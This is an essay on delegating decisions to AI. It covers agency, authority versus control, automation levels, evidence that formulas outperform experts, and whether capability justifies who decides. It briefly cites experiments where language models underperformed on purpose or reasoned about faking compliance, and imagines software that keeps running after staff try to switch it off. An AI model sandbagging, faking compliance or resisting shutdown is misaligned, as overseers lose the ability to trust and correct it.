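# Human agency and the delegation of decisions to AI systems of limited intelligence

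## What is human agency, and what does it mean to delegate a decision?

People have always delegated some decisions to others, such as doctors, lawyers, managers and elected officials. They now also delegate decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems that rank job applicants, recommend a treatment, draft a plan or complete a purchase without asking again. A common argument is that people should keep the planning and deciding because AI is less capable than they are, and its proponents often compare AI to a cat, a dog or a child. Testing this argument requires distinguishing between agency, autonomy, control and authority. People use these terms interchangeably because their meanings are close, but the argument can look stronger or weaker depending on which one they have in mind.

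### Agency and autonomy

Agency is the capacity to set ends, choose among options for reasons, and act so that the choice makes a difference. Philosophers usually start from a less demanding definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and the standard account, which descends from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, ties action to intentions and reasons. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents because they care which of their desires move them to act. Other philosophers attribute a minimal agency to organisms that may have no beliefs or desires at all. Because the term covers such a wide range of beings, calling something an agent settles very little about which decisions one should let it make.

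In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) describe agency as a profile of seven capacities instead of seeking a single definition. An agent can represent its surroundings and its own possible actions; have goals; assign expected values to those actions; select one; plan and monitor itself over time; learn when results differ from expectations; and do all this more or less without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and settles on a reef scores low on these capacities, as does a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. Humans score high on them and have others, such as self-reflection and the ability to regulate their conduct by norms.

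The profile is useful because a system can be strong in one capacity and almost entirely lack another. Chai and Railton observe that humans still mostly set the goals of AI agents, while the agents form the sub-goals and the plan. For example, a passenger names the destination and the driverless car works out the rest. This description fits when the person has stated a goal, but AI agents also take vague instructions in ordinary language, and *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) attributes much of their discretion to the need to interpret such instructions. Someone who tells an assistant to "sort out my week" has left most of the goals open, and the program will fill them in.

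A person is autonomous when they govern their life by values and reasons they accept as their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) contrasts such reasons with those produced by manipulation or other distorting forces. A man who efficiently carries out plans that a manipulative relative has put into his head has a lot of agency but little autonomy. Delegating a decision does not in itself reduce autonomy. A patient who tells her surgeon to do whatever he thinks best gives up a series of choices, but she may still be fully autonomous, provided she has her own reasons for trusting him.

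Engineers use the word "autonomy" in a different sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers built it to run without the user. In this sense, a program that can only call a calculator, but does so all day in the background, has high autonomy and little agency. An agent that has many tools but asks the user before every step has low autonomy and high agency. Feng and colleagues conclude that designers can choose the level of autonomy separately from the level of ability. Other scales separate the two less clearly. In the scale by Morris and colleagues, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents alongside several others, higher levels of autonomy come with more able systems. Feng and colleagues seem right that designers can choose the two separately, since a designer can make even a very able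 system ask permission.

### Authority and control

Authority is the right to decide, while control is actual influence over what happens. Economists have explained in detail how a person can have one without the other.

Suppose a hospital skin clinic receives 120 referral letters a week and has 30 early appointments. A dermatologist decides which patients see a specialist first. Software processes the letters and produces a ranked list. She can change any line, and the list does not go out until she signs it. One week she has time to read six letters properly, makes one or two corrections, and signs the list.

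Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, would say that she has formal authority over all 120 places and real authority over about six. Their model has a principal, the party that hands over work or a decision, and a subordinate who proposes a project. The principal finds out what she needs to know with probability E, at a cost in effort g(E), and then picks what she likes best, worth B to her. Otherwise she depends on the subordinate, who is informed with probability e and proposes his own favourite, worth on average only a fraction α of B to her. Her expected payoff is

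u = E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

We can treat each letter as one decision and assume that the software always has a proposal (e = 1) and that its ranking gives the dermatologist 80 per cent of what her own would (α = 0.8). With E = 6/120 = 0.05, her payoff before the cost of effort is 0.05B + 0.95 × 0.8B, or 0.81B. This is a good result, but her own judgement settled only one letter in twenty. In the model, an uninformed principal does best to approve, because if she overrules a proposal blindly she will probably pick something worse, so the dermatologist is not being lazy when she signs the rest unread. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both shift real authority to the subordinate, and a clinic with 120 letters and one free hour has both.

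Parts of the model need changing before they apply to software. A human subordinate may favour a project because it advances his career or spares him work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, think most current AI agents arguably have no such hidden agenda, although they cite controlled experiments in which language models underperformed on purpose or reasoned about faking compliance. Even without a hidden agenda, α can fall below 1 because the designers gave the system an imperfect objective. For example, the clinic's software may have learned to predict which patients earlier doctors hurried through, when the clinic wanted to know who was ill.

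Delegating to a program also changes the benefits. Aghion and Tirole find two main gains from transferring formal authority outright to a subordinate. He works harder to inform himself because nobody can overrule him, and he is more willing to take the job. Neither gain has an obvious counterpart in a program. The remaining benefits are the time the principal saves and anything the program does better than she would.

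People just as commonly influence decisions they have no right to make. Whoever chooses which options reach the person who signs has power over the outcome. This power is called agenda control. By contrast, *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) describes a critic who can identify a problem but has no authority to stop the work. A nurse who spots a misplaced patient on the signed list could be in the same position.

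### Delegation

Delegation means giving another party, the delegate, authority to make a decision or carry out a task on one's behalf. *Babysitting AI Agents* defines it more narrowly, as the transfer of authority to execute a task. Tomašev and colleagues define it more broadly, so that delegation also assigns responsibility, and with it accountability for the outcome. This broader definition is harder to meet when the delegate is a machine. One can give a program authority to book appointments, but it is not at all clear what it would mean for the program to be accountable for a missed cancer. Chai and Railton expect responsibility to fall on the producer or the user for the near future.

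Delegated authority also has limits. Under Herbert Simon's 1951 definition of authority, which Aghion and Tirole quote, a worker accepts the boss's orders only within a certain area. A principal can limit a delegate in a similar way. The clinic might let the software order the routine referrals but forbid it to reject any. Where to set the limits depends partly on the task. Tomašev and colleagues list, among other things, how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, and whether anyone can undo it. For example, a person can still reconsider an email that a program has drafted but not sent.

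In decision support, AI informs or recommends and a person keeps the final choice. The skin clinic officially uses decision support, but it delegated the decisions in the 114 letters that someone signed but nobody read.

### The stages of a decision

A decision has parts that different parties can carry out, so the question "Who decides?" is often too coarse. It helps to separate the parts of the clinic's decision.

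The staff need a goal. Seeing the right patients "first" might mean preventing deaths from melanoma, relieving the worst suffering, or making sure that nobody waits beyond some limit, and these goals produce different lists. Then someone has to find the options. Besides reordering the 120 names, the clinic could review photographs, send some patients to a nurse, or open on a Saturday. A program built to rank letters can't produce these other options.

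The next step is to predict how likely each patient is to have cancer and how fast each will get worse. Weighing is a separate step, though a single score easily hides it. Suppose patient A has a 10 per cent risk of cancer and pain of 1 on a ten-point scale, while patient B has a 2 per cent risk and pain of 9. If each point of pain counts as much as k percentage points of risk, A scores 10 + k and B scores 2 + 9k. The scores are equal when k is 1; A goes first when k is lower, and B when it is higher. Better predictions would not settle what k should be, but any software that ranks the two patients contains a value for k or something equivalent.

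The clinic then chooses the order and acts on it by sending out appointments. Some months later it should review the results, especially those of patients near the bottom of the list whose cancers were found elsewhere.

How much of the decision the clinic delegates depends on the kind of system it buys. An adviser attaches a risk estimate to each letter. A recommender proposes a complete order in which to see the patients. An acting agent books the patients and moves another one up when someone cancels.

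| Stage | Adviser | Recommender | Acting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Staff | Staff | Staff, except where their instructions are vague |
| Finding options | Staff | Software | Software |
| Predicting results | Software | Software | Software |
| Weighing them | Staff | Software | Software |
| Choosing | Staff | Staff | Software |
| Acting | Staff | Staff | Software |
| Reviewing | Staff | Staff | Staff, largely from the software's own records |

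The step from adviser to recommender deserves more attention than it usually gets. It looks small because the dermatologist still makes the choice, but the recommender now weighs the options, including how much pain should count against how much risk.

Engineers had a scheme of this kind long before language models. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) applied a scale of automation, from low to high, to four stages of information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The scale goes back to ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment remotely. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of alternatives, at 3 a few, at 4 a single suggestion, and at 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves.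 At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts and then informs the person: always at 7, on request at 8, and at 9 only if its program calls for it. At level 10 it decides and acts without regard to the person.

Combining the stages with the levels shows that one system can be highly automated at one stage and barely automated at another. The clinic's software might collect and analyse the letters with no human help, operate at level 5 for the decision, and leave the appointments to a secretary, who makes them by telephone. The scale also shows differences that are easy to miss in practice. At level 5 the list is not sent until the dermatologist signs it, whereas at level 6 it goes out at noon unless she objects, even if she was too busy to respond.

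The four stages leave out setting the goal and reviewing the result. That made sense for engineers whose operators already had a fixed purpose, but it is a gap in an account of human agency, which begins with setting goals. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, that such models may also fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that more automation need not mean less human control, because a design can have a lot of both. The grid is best used to describe who does what, and it does not predict how well the arrangement will work.

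Feng and colleagues name each level of their scale for AI agents after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. The operator directs everything, while the consultant gives preferences and feedback as the agent leads. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) summarizes the approver as hearing from the agent only when a specified risk requires approval, and the observer as able only to monitor. The dermatologist with her Monday list is nominally an approver of everything, but she does not even observe most of the letters.

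### General intelligence and competence at one decision

General intelligence is the ability to cope with many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, while decision-specific competence is the ability to make one kind of decision well, regardless of what else the decider can do. Chai and Railton draw a similar line between generalist and specialist agents. Their example of a specialist is AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself and is superb at choosing moves but useless for anything else. They add that specialist systems are often more accurate and reliable than generalists within their field, but that this comes with a poorer ability to generalise.

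The clinic needs competence at sorting referral letters. A modest program may do this better than a brilliant heart surgeon without being more intelligent than the surgeon. However, the task is not always narrow. Most letters describe a mole, an age and a family history, but occasionally one mentions in its last line that the patient is about to start a drug that suppresses the immune system, or that she is the only carer for a dying husband and cannot travel. Sorting that letter well takes knowledge that the usual cases don't require. Low general intelligence therefore counts against a delegate, but how much depends on how often such letters come and whether the system passes them to a person.

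### Three questions that people run together

The clinic can judge whether the AI decides well mostly from evidence. Once the staff have set a goal and the weights, they can compare the software's order with the diagnoses that followed and with the order the dermatologist would have chosen.

To find out whether people remain able to decide, we would need to see how the dermatologist and her trainees manage when the software breaks down after five years of use. Chai and Railton imagine a personal assistant at least as competent as its user, who might lose skills or never acquire them, and begin to doubt whether she is in a position to question its suggestions. The danger in their example arises because the assistant is good, so evidence that an AI decides well can be a reason to worry about its users' ability to decide. Their account of agency also suggests why. Agents learn by acting and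 seeing how the results differ from what they expected, so a person who delegates the acting may also lose that feedback.

Performance alone cannot settle who has the right to decide. The later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy as the aspect of persons that ought to prevent paternalistic interference in their lives. A patient who turns down an early appointment may be choosing badly, but the choice is still hers. No single patient's autonomy can settle the order of the list, because that order divides a scarce good among 120 people. The dermatologist decides it because the hospital gave her that role, and she can be asked for her reasons. Some people would also require meaningful human control, which means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and that someone responsible answers for what it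 does. Chai and Railton, looking much further ahead, suggest that AI agents might one day take part in their own right in decisions that affect them. This is also a claim about who has standing to decide, and a good record at sorting letters would not establish it.

The argument that people should decide because AI is less capable is, on its face, about whether AI decides well. Its conclusion about who should decide follows only if the right to decide belongs to whoever is more capable.

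## Should the more capable decider always decide?

The argument for keeping people in charge has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Whichever party is more capable should make the decision.
2. People are more capable than present AI systems.
3. So people should keep planning and deciding.

The conclusion follows only if "capable" means the same thing in both premises. Comparisons with a cat or a child suggest that it means general intelligence, which makes the first premise doubtful. A hospital has a radiologist read its X-rays even if another employee is more intelligent. If "capable" instead means competent at the decision in question, the first premise is much easier to accept. But the second premise then needs separate evidence for each kind of decision, which a general ranking of people above AI does not provide.

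Whether the second premise is true depends on what current systems can do. Researchers have been testing the first premise since the 1920s, mostly unintentionally, by comparing experts with formulas that have no general intelligence.

### Three versions of the argument

The premises above state a comparative version, in which the better decider decides. Some people who say that AI "isn't good enough" have a threshold version in mind, in which a party may decide only if it meets a minimum standard, and they think AI falls short. The two versions can give different answers. Suppose the dermatologist in the skin clinic, putting the letters in order herself, would give early appointments to 94 of every 100 patients with melanoma, and the software would do so for 90. Under the comparative version, she should decide. If the hospital sets a threshold of 85, either may decide, and the hospital can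 choose between them on other grounds, such as how much time she has. If an update then raises the software's figure to 96, the software should decide under the comparative version, but the hospital may still choose either under the threshold version.

Thresholds are closer to how people usually authorise one another. A driving test establishes whether someone drives well enough, regardless of whether others drive better. But people who make a threshold argument against AI usually give it too little support. They have to say where the threshold is and show that the system falls below it, and showing that a person would do better doesn't establish either point.

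The view that the more capable decider should always decide leaves out authority. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher Moor (1979) observes that many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power to make them, and that power comes from an election.

A third version holds that machines calculate but lack judgement. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum defended a strong form of it in 1976. In a passage that Moor quotes, he concedes that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may get some of them right, but says they do so "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gives a reason to think something similar about moral decisions. People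 know that torture is wrong partly because they have felt pain, and a computer without consciousness or feeling could know it only superficially. The piece adds that the problem is not that computers would make morally worse decisions. The objection would therefore apply even to a machine with a flawless record, so it is different in kind from the claim that AI is less capable.

### Competence as a matter of evidence

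Moor answered claims of this sort by arguing that competence is an empirical matter, and that people can gather evidence about how well a computer performs each intellectual activity. He directed the point at optimists as well as critics. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had announced in 1958 that machines would, in the "visible future", handle the same range of problems as the human mind, while Hubert Dreyfus thought significant further progress extremely unlikely. Moor thought neither side had the evidence to support its prediction. One of his examples shows why a single overall ranking is of little use. The program DENDRAL was an expert, even compared with the best humans, at working out the structure of certain families of molecules from mass-spectrometer data, but in most other areas of chemistry its hypotheses were at a novice's level or worse.

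The evidence needed to show that a decider is competent depends on the kind of decision. Under what Moor calls clear standards, anyone can classify each decision as correct or incorrect. If a bettor routinely picks the winning horse, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Under fuzzy standards, such as those for grading, nobody can count how many of a professor's decisions were "correct", so an assessor has to look at the reasons for individual grades. Moor thought that computers could pass this test too. MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on drugs for bacterial infections, used more than 200 rules and could explain which considerations had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

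Moor argues, against Weizenbaum, that an outsider to human life can still be competent to make decisions about it. A visiting physician may make better medical decisions than anyone in the community, and a computer that never has an infection may still be very good at treating one. Moor also points out that the "bases" of a computer's decisions, in Weizenbaum's argument, could mean either the machine's internal workings or the justifications it offers, and that Weizenbaum has not shown that either must be unacceptable.

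That seems right as a reply to "always and necessarily", but it is less reassuring about how to judge competence under fuzzy standards today. MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules that produced its advice, so a physician who checked the explanation was checking the decision. A language model can write a fluent case for either side of a dispute, so a good justification from one is weaker evidence that it decided well.

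Moor's approach also gives reason not to trust computers too readily. He imagines a company spokesman who announces that a computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, when it has only identified the 20 per cent of employees with the least seniority. The computer may be competent at sorting dates, but that is no evidence about whether the company should dismiss anyone.

### Formulas against experts

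In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Burgess of 3,000 men on parole. For each man, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as type of crime, age and number of previous offences, were favourable and how many were unfavourable. Prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the earliest such comparison they know of.

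The results were mixed. When two of the psychiatrists predicted that a man would succeed on parole, they were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for the count. When they predicted failure, they were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for the count. The psychiatrists could also leave doubtful cases undecided, while the count had to cover every man. These percentages come from Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, excerpted at length in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

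The psychologist Paul Meehl gathered every comparison he could find between people's predictions and those of a statistical formula. Theodore Sarbin's study of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota is typical. A clerk put two numbers, high-school rank and an aptitude score, into an equation that predicted college grades. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, made their own predictions using the same two numbers, further test results, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect prediction, the counsellors' predictions correlated .35 with the men's grades and .69 with the women's. The equation's predictions correlated .45 and .70.

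Meehl counted 16 to 20 studies comparing statistical methods with clinicians, depending on which ones are included. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the clinician or better. Grove and Meehl later stopped counting that study as an exception because it had inflated a statistic. In 1954, Meehl was careful about what these results established. Nearly all the studies predicted success in training, return to crime or recovery from a major psychosis, and he noted that too little was known about how skilled the clinicians were.

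William Grove and his co-workers later collected studies published in English since the 1920s that predicted health or human behaviour and reported the accuracy of both a human judgement and a mechanical procedure. They found 136 studies, with 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They excluded studies in which the two methods predicted for different people or each had facts the other lacked, but kept those in which one had everything the other had and more. The human had this advantage in most of the studies, and the mechanical procedure never had it.

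Grove and Meehl counted a difference as decisive if it was about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinician did better in 8, and the two were roughly even in the other 64. They looked for something the 8 had in common, hoping to find an area in which clinicians did better, but found nothing. Neither training nor experience made much difference. The full report, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), puts the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10 per cent and finds a substantial advantage in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

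The experts often did about as well as the equations, but the results still count against the first premise if "capable" means generally intelligent. Every clinician in these studies had far more general intelligence than an equation, and usually more information too. If general intelligence were the right guide to who should decide, the clinicians should have outperformed the equations in most comparisons, but they did so in only 6 per cent.

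### Why such crude formulas do well

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) shows that careful tuning by statisticians is mostly unnecessary for the equations to win. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. In a "proper" model, the statistician chooses the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes studied "improper" models, in which the weights come from intuition, are all equal, or are even random.

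In one of Dawes's examples, the psychology department at the University of Oregon tested how well it could predict its professors' later ratings of 111 graduate students. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated .19 with the professors', though Dawes could use only 23 students for this comparison because the committee had changed its scale. A proper model based on an entrance-exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached .38 when he tested it on students it had not been fitted to. A model that put the same three predictors on a common scale and weighted them equally reached .48.

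The table gives the correlations for this comparison and four others that Dawes reports. To build the "model of the judges", researchers fitted a linear model to the judges' predictions and used it in place of the judges. The random models kept only the direction of each predictor, so that good grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour.

| What was predicted | Judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
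|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 |
| Graduate grades, judged by students at Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 |
| Graduate grades, judged by students at Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 |

Random weights do about as well as a model of the expert's own policy, because changing the weights changes the ranking surprisingly little as long as each weight has the right sign. Suppose X and Y are two unrelated facts about a person, measured on a common scale. One judge thinks X matters twice as much as Y and scores people by 2X + Y, while another thinks the reverse and uses X + 2Y. Their scores still correlate at (2 × 1 + 1 × 2)/5 = .80.

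Adding several weak predictors also helps more than one might expect. If M standardised predictors correlate on average c with the outcome and r with one another, their plain sum correlates with the outcome at

M·c / √(M + M(M − 1)·r).

With three predictors that each correlate .3 with the outcome (c = .3) and .2 with one another (r = .2), the formula's correlation with the outcome is .9/√4.2, or about .44, well above the .3 for any one predictor alone. The formula applies the same weights to every applicant, whereas a tired committee member may give more weight to grades in the morning and to letters of recommendation after lunch.

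Equal weights are not always best. Regression predicted better than equal weights for the 861 patients, where there was plenty of data to fit, but worse in the smaller student samples. Grove and Meehl likewise find that properly weighted models did best overall and that simple sums did not seem to work as well.

Dawes attributes the experts' trouble to people being good at selecting and coding information but bad at combining it. He cites a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded particular features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that combined the features the doctors had recorded did.

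The formula in this comparison depended on people who knew which features of a biopsy to look for and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction. The equation could not have supplied that knowledge. The first premise assumes a single decision that one party should make, but the evidence favours splitting the decision into stages, with people choosing what to look for and a formula combining what they find.

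Denver's choice of police ammunition in the 1970s shows how the split can work for a decision about values. The police wanted a new bullet, civil-liberties groups opposed it, and both sides called in ballistics experts. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve and got three criteria: stopping an armed person from firing back, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. The ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these criteria without recommending one. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it. The calculation was simple, but it required each group to answer only the questions it was competent to answer.

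Critics often object that the studies used the wrong experts. Dawes replies that these critics never produce better ones. Only 5 of 29 clinical psychologists beat the equal-weight model at telling neurosis from psychosis. In a study of bankruptcy prediction, 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would fail. Their predictions were correct for 44.4 firms on average, while predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were correct for 48.

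A university dean made a different complaint about the low correlations, that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes answered that a correlation of .4 accounts for 16 per cent of the variation in later ratings and one of .2 for only 4 per cent, and that perhaps nobody can predict the rest. This is awkward for the threshold version because neither the committee nor the formula predicts a student's future well. A demanding threshold would disqualify both, but the department still has to admit somebody.

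### The bail study

Judges who set bail decide whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial, largely by predicting what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with a machine-learning algorithm at this task.

Comparing judges with an algorithm is hard because the data show whether released defendants committed crimes, but not what jailed defendants would have done. If the algorithm would release someone whom the judge jailed, there is no outcome to check its decision against. Kleinberg and colleagues partly address this by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random.

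An invented example shows why that helps. Two judges each receive 100 randomly assigned defendants, so the two groups are much alike. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 commit a crime. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. An algorithm then selects ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail, which brings the total jailed to 20, the same as under the strict judge. Because all 90 were actually released, the records show which of them committed a crime. If the algorithm's ten include 8 of the 18 offenders, 10 crimes remain, compared with 14 under the strict judge.

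In a policy simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, following the algorithm would cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent with no increase in crime. Crime fell in every category, including violent crime, and they found that the same policy could also reduce racial disparities.

These are upper figures from a simulation, and no court ran the experiment. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with the view that the more intelligent party should decide. The algorithm can't follow an argument in court or tell that a witness is frightened, but it is better at one prediction that matters a great deal to the people in jail and to those a released defendant might harm.

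### Limits of the evidence

A formula uses only the facts it was built to include. The clinic's software may handle thousands of ordinary letters well and then miss the rare one that mentions an immunosuppressant drug in its last line. Average accuracy is a poor guide to such cases because they are too rare to change it much, even when the error is fatal.

People can override a formula when it misses something, but they tend to see exceptions where there are none. Dawes thinks clinicians remember the patients for whom they beat the formula and forget the others. He recalls a veterans' hospital that gave up a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made "obvious errors", although to his knowledge no clinician had ever outperformed it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, reports that 90 per cent of the bail judges studied did worse than the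 algorithm in the cases where they overrode it. The immunosuppressant is still just as important, but "there might be something the formula missed" is true of every case, so it can't be a sufficient reason to override the formula in any particular one.

Missing outcomes are harder to correct for. Random assignment of cases helps with defendants whom some judges jail and others release, but no one observes what defendants would have done if even the most lenient judge keeps them in jail. Any estimate for them has to assume that they resemble people who went free. The Oregon figures have a similar weakness, since the professors rated only students whom the committee had admitted. If the committee was good at turning away weak applicants, its correlation of .19 does not reflect that. Selecting the top applicants also narrows the differences among those who remain, which tends to lower correlations,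 and it probably lowers the committee's most because the committee made the selection.

A high success rate may also depend on conditions the user doesn't know about. The philosopher Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, imagines a classifier that tells wolflike dogs from wolves with high reported accuracy. All the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, and the program has learned to detect snow. Somebody who relies on it to decide whether to adopt an animal photographed in a summer garden could take home a wolf. Babushkina concludes that a responsible decider has to evaluate the reasons for believing an output rather than simply accept it. That seems too demanding for every routine use of a well-tested formula, but reasonable when the case may differ from those in the test.

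Perhaps the most serious limit is that the measured outcome may not be the one people want. Faculty ratings, for example, are not the same as a good career in psychology. Judges may care especially about violent crime or racial fairness, so Kleinberg and colleagues checked those outcomes separately from overall crime. Where nobody can make such a check, saying that a system decides better means only that it scores better on its target.

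This is also a difficulty for Moor, who concludes that computers should never decide our basic goals and values but may decide a great deal within them. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, objects that values are too intertwined with computer decision making to be kept out. The clinic's ranked list supports her, because it has to give pain some weight relative to the risk of cancer, whether or not anyone has chosen that weight. But people can find the weight and set it themselves, as the Denver policymakers did with their criteria, so Moor's rule may still work as a requirement for designers.

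Subject to these limits, the studies are strong evidence against the general-intelligence reading of the first premise for decisions that recur often, rest on facts people can code, and have outcomes they can later observe. The studies are much less informative about planning a new hospital or deciding what the clinic is for, where there may be no series of similar cases to learn from.

### If AI becomes the better decider

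Suppose the comparative argument is sound in every respect except that AI has improved:

1. Whichever party is more capable should make the decision.
2. AI systems are more capable than people.
3. So AI systems should do the planning and deciding.

This argument has the same form and first premise as the original. Anyone who wants people to stay in charge because they are more capable is therefore committed to handing over control when they no longer are. The word "present" in the original second premise makes its conclusion temporary. The time to hand over control may already have come for some decisions. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, a consistent believer in the comparative principle should let the algorithm decide which defendants wait in jail for trial.

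Many people would refuse to let an algorithm decide a defendant's case, even if it were more capable than a judge. They might say that a defendant is entitled to a hearing before a person who can answer for the result. That may be an excellent reason, but it would apply equally to a perfect algorithm, so it isn't about capability. They could object less to a rule that lets anyone above a threshold of capability decide, because it would permit a better AI to decide without requiring that it do so. But that rule gives no reason to choose the person over the AI when both meet the threshold.

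Moor largely accepts that computers should make the decisions they can make more competently than people. If a computer's diagnoses would save many lives, he sees a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if people would like to make the decision themselves. He would even stop people from overriding computer-driven cars if accidents soared whenever they did. But he rejects the converse rule, that computers should never make decisions humans can make more competently, because it may be worth losing some competence to spare people dangerous or very dull work. His one fixed limit is that computers should not decide our basic goals. He defends it on the ground that we want computers to work for our ends, rather than that they would choose goals badly.

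The opposite worry is that people should withhold control from systems more capable than themselves. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues against building systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He thinks they would be inherently uncontrollable because people could neither understand nor predict them. Even if such systems reliably did what humans wanted, he believes many of the dangers would remain, including the concentration of power in the few companies that ran them.

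Aguirre's claim about control is open to question. People already have some control over experts they cannot fully understand, because they can consult rival experts or dismiss those who fail. His claim is strongest for a system that could outthink everyone using these methods, since the methods might not work on it.

Someone could consistently want to keep control from today's AI because it is too limited and from future AI because it is too capable. But that person would favour human control whether people or the AI were more capable, so relative capability can't be what justifies it. Aguirre's proposal is more selective. He favours "Tool AI", which can be extremely capable as long as people can still control it and it doesn't combine all three of autonomy, generality and superhuman intelligence. On that view, the clinic could use software that ranks letters far better than any dermatologist.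 The hospital would have more reason to worry if the same software could also rewrite its own instructions, move money between departments and keep running after staff tried to switch it off.

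## Is AI less capable than people, animals or children?

People often say that AI is less intelligent than a cat to support the premise that people are more capable than AI, since people are more capable than cats. This inference is valid only if both comparisons use the same scale, as comparisons of height do. It fails if they involve different abilities. For example, a cat is better than any chatbot at judging a jump onto a wardrobe, and a dermatologist is better than any cat at reading a referral letter, but this doesn't show whether the dermatologist reads letters better than the chatbot.

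### What LeCun said about cats

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, made the cat comparison famous. In a February 2023 post, reproduced in Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?*, he wrote that researchers would have to reach cat-level and dog-level AI before human-level AI. He added that a house cat has "way more common sense and understanding of the world than any ...". An LLM (large language model), such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. LeCun called this method "kind of a hack" in a lecture described in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*.

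LeCun was more specific in February 2024, when he said that a cat can remember, understand the physical world, plan complex actions and reason to some extent, "actually much better than the biggest LLMs" (*Meta's A.I. Chief Yann LeCun Explains Why a House Cat Is Smarter*, 2024). These are four separate abilities, so a model could acquire one and still lack the others.

LeCun was arguing that nobody needs to fear AI yet, not that AI shouldn't make decisions. In May 2024, a researcher leaving OpenAI called for work on controlling very intelligent AI. Fudzilla's *A.I. is dumber than a cat, claims Meta man* (2024) reports LeCun's reply that people first needed at least "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something that could outsmart a cat. In a Wall Street Journal interview that October, quoted by Mind Matters, he said AI had become important to Meta for translation and content moderation.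 Moderation involves deciding which posts to remove, so Meta was delegating many decisions to AI even though LeCun ranked the best AI below a cat.

Language Log points out that "smart" can refer to many different abilities, and that language models, unlike cats, can summarise the news and cite scholarly articles, although they may invent both the news and the articles.

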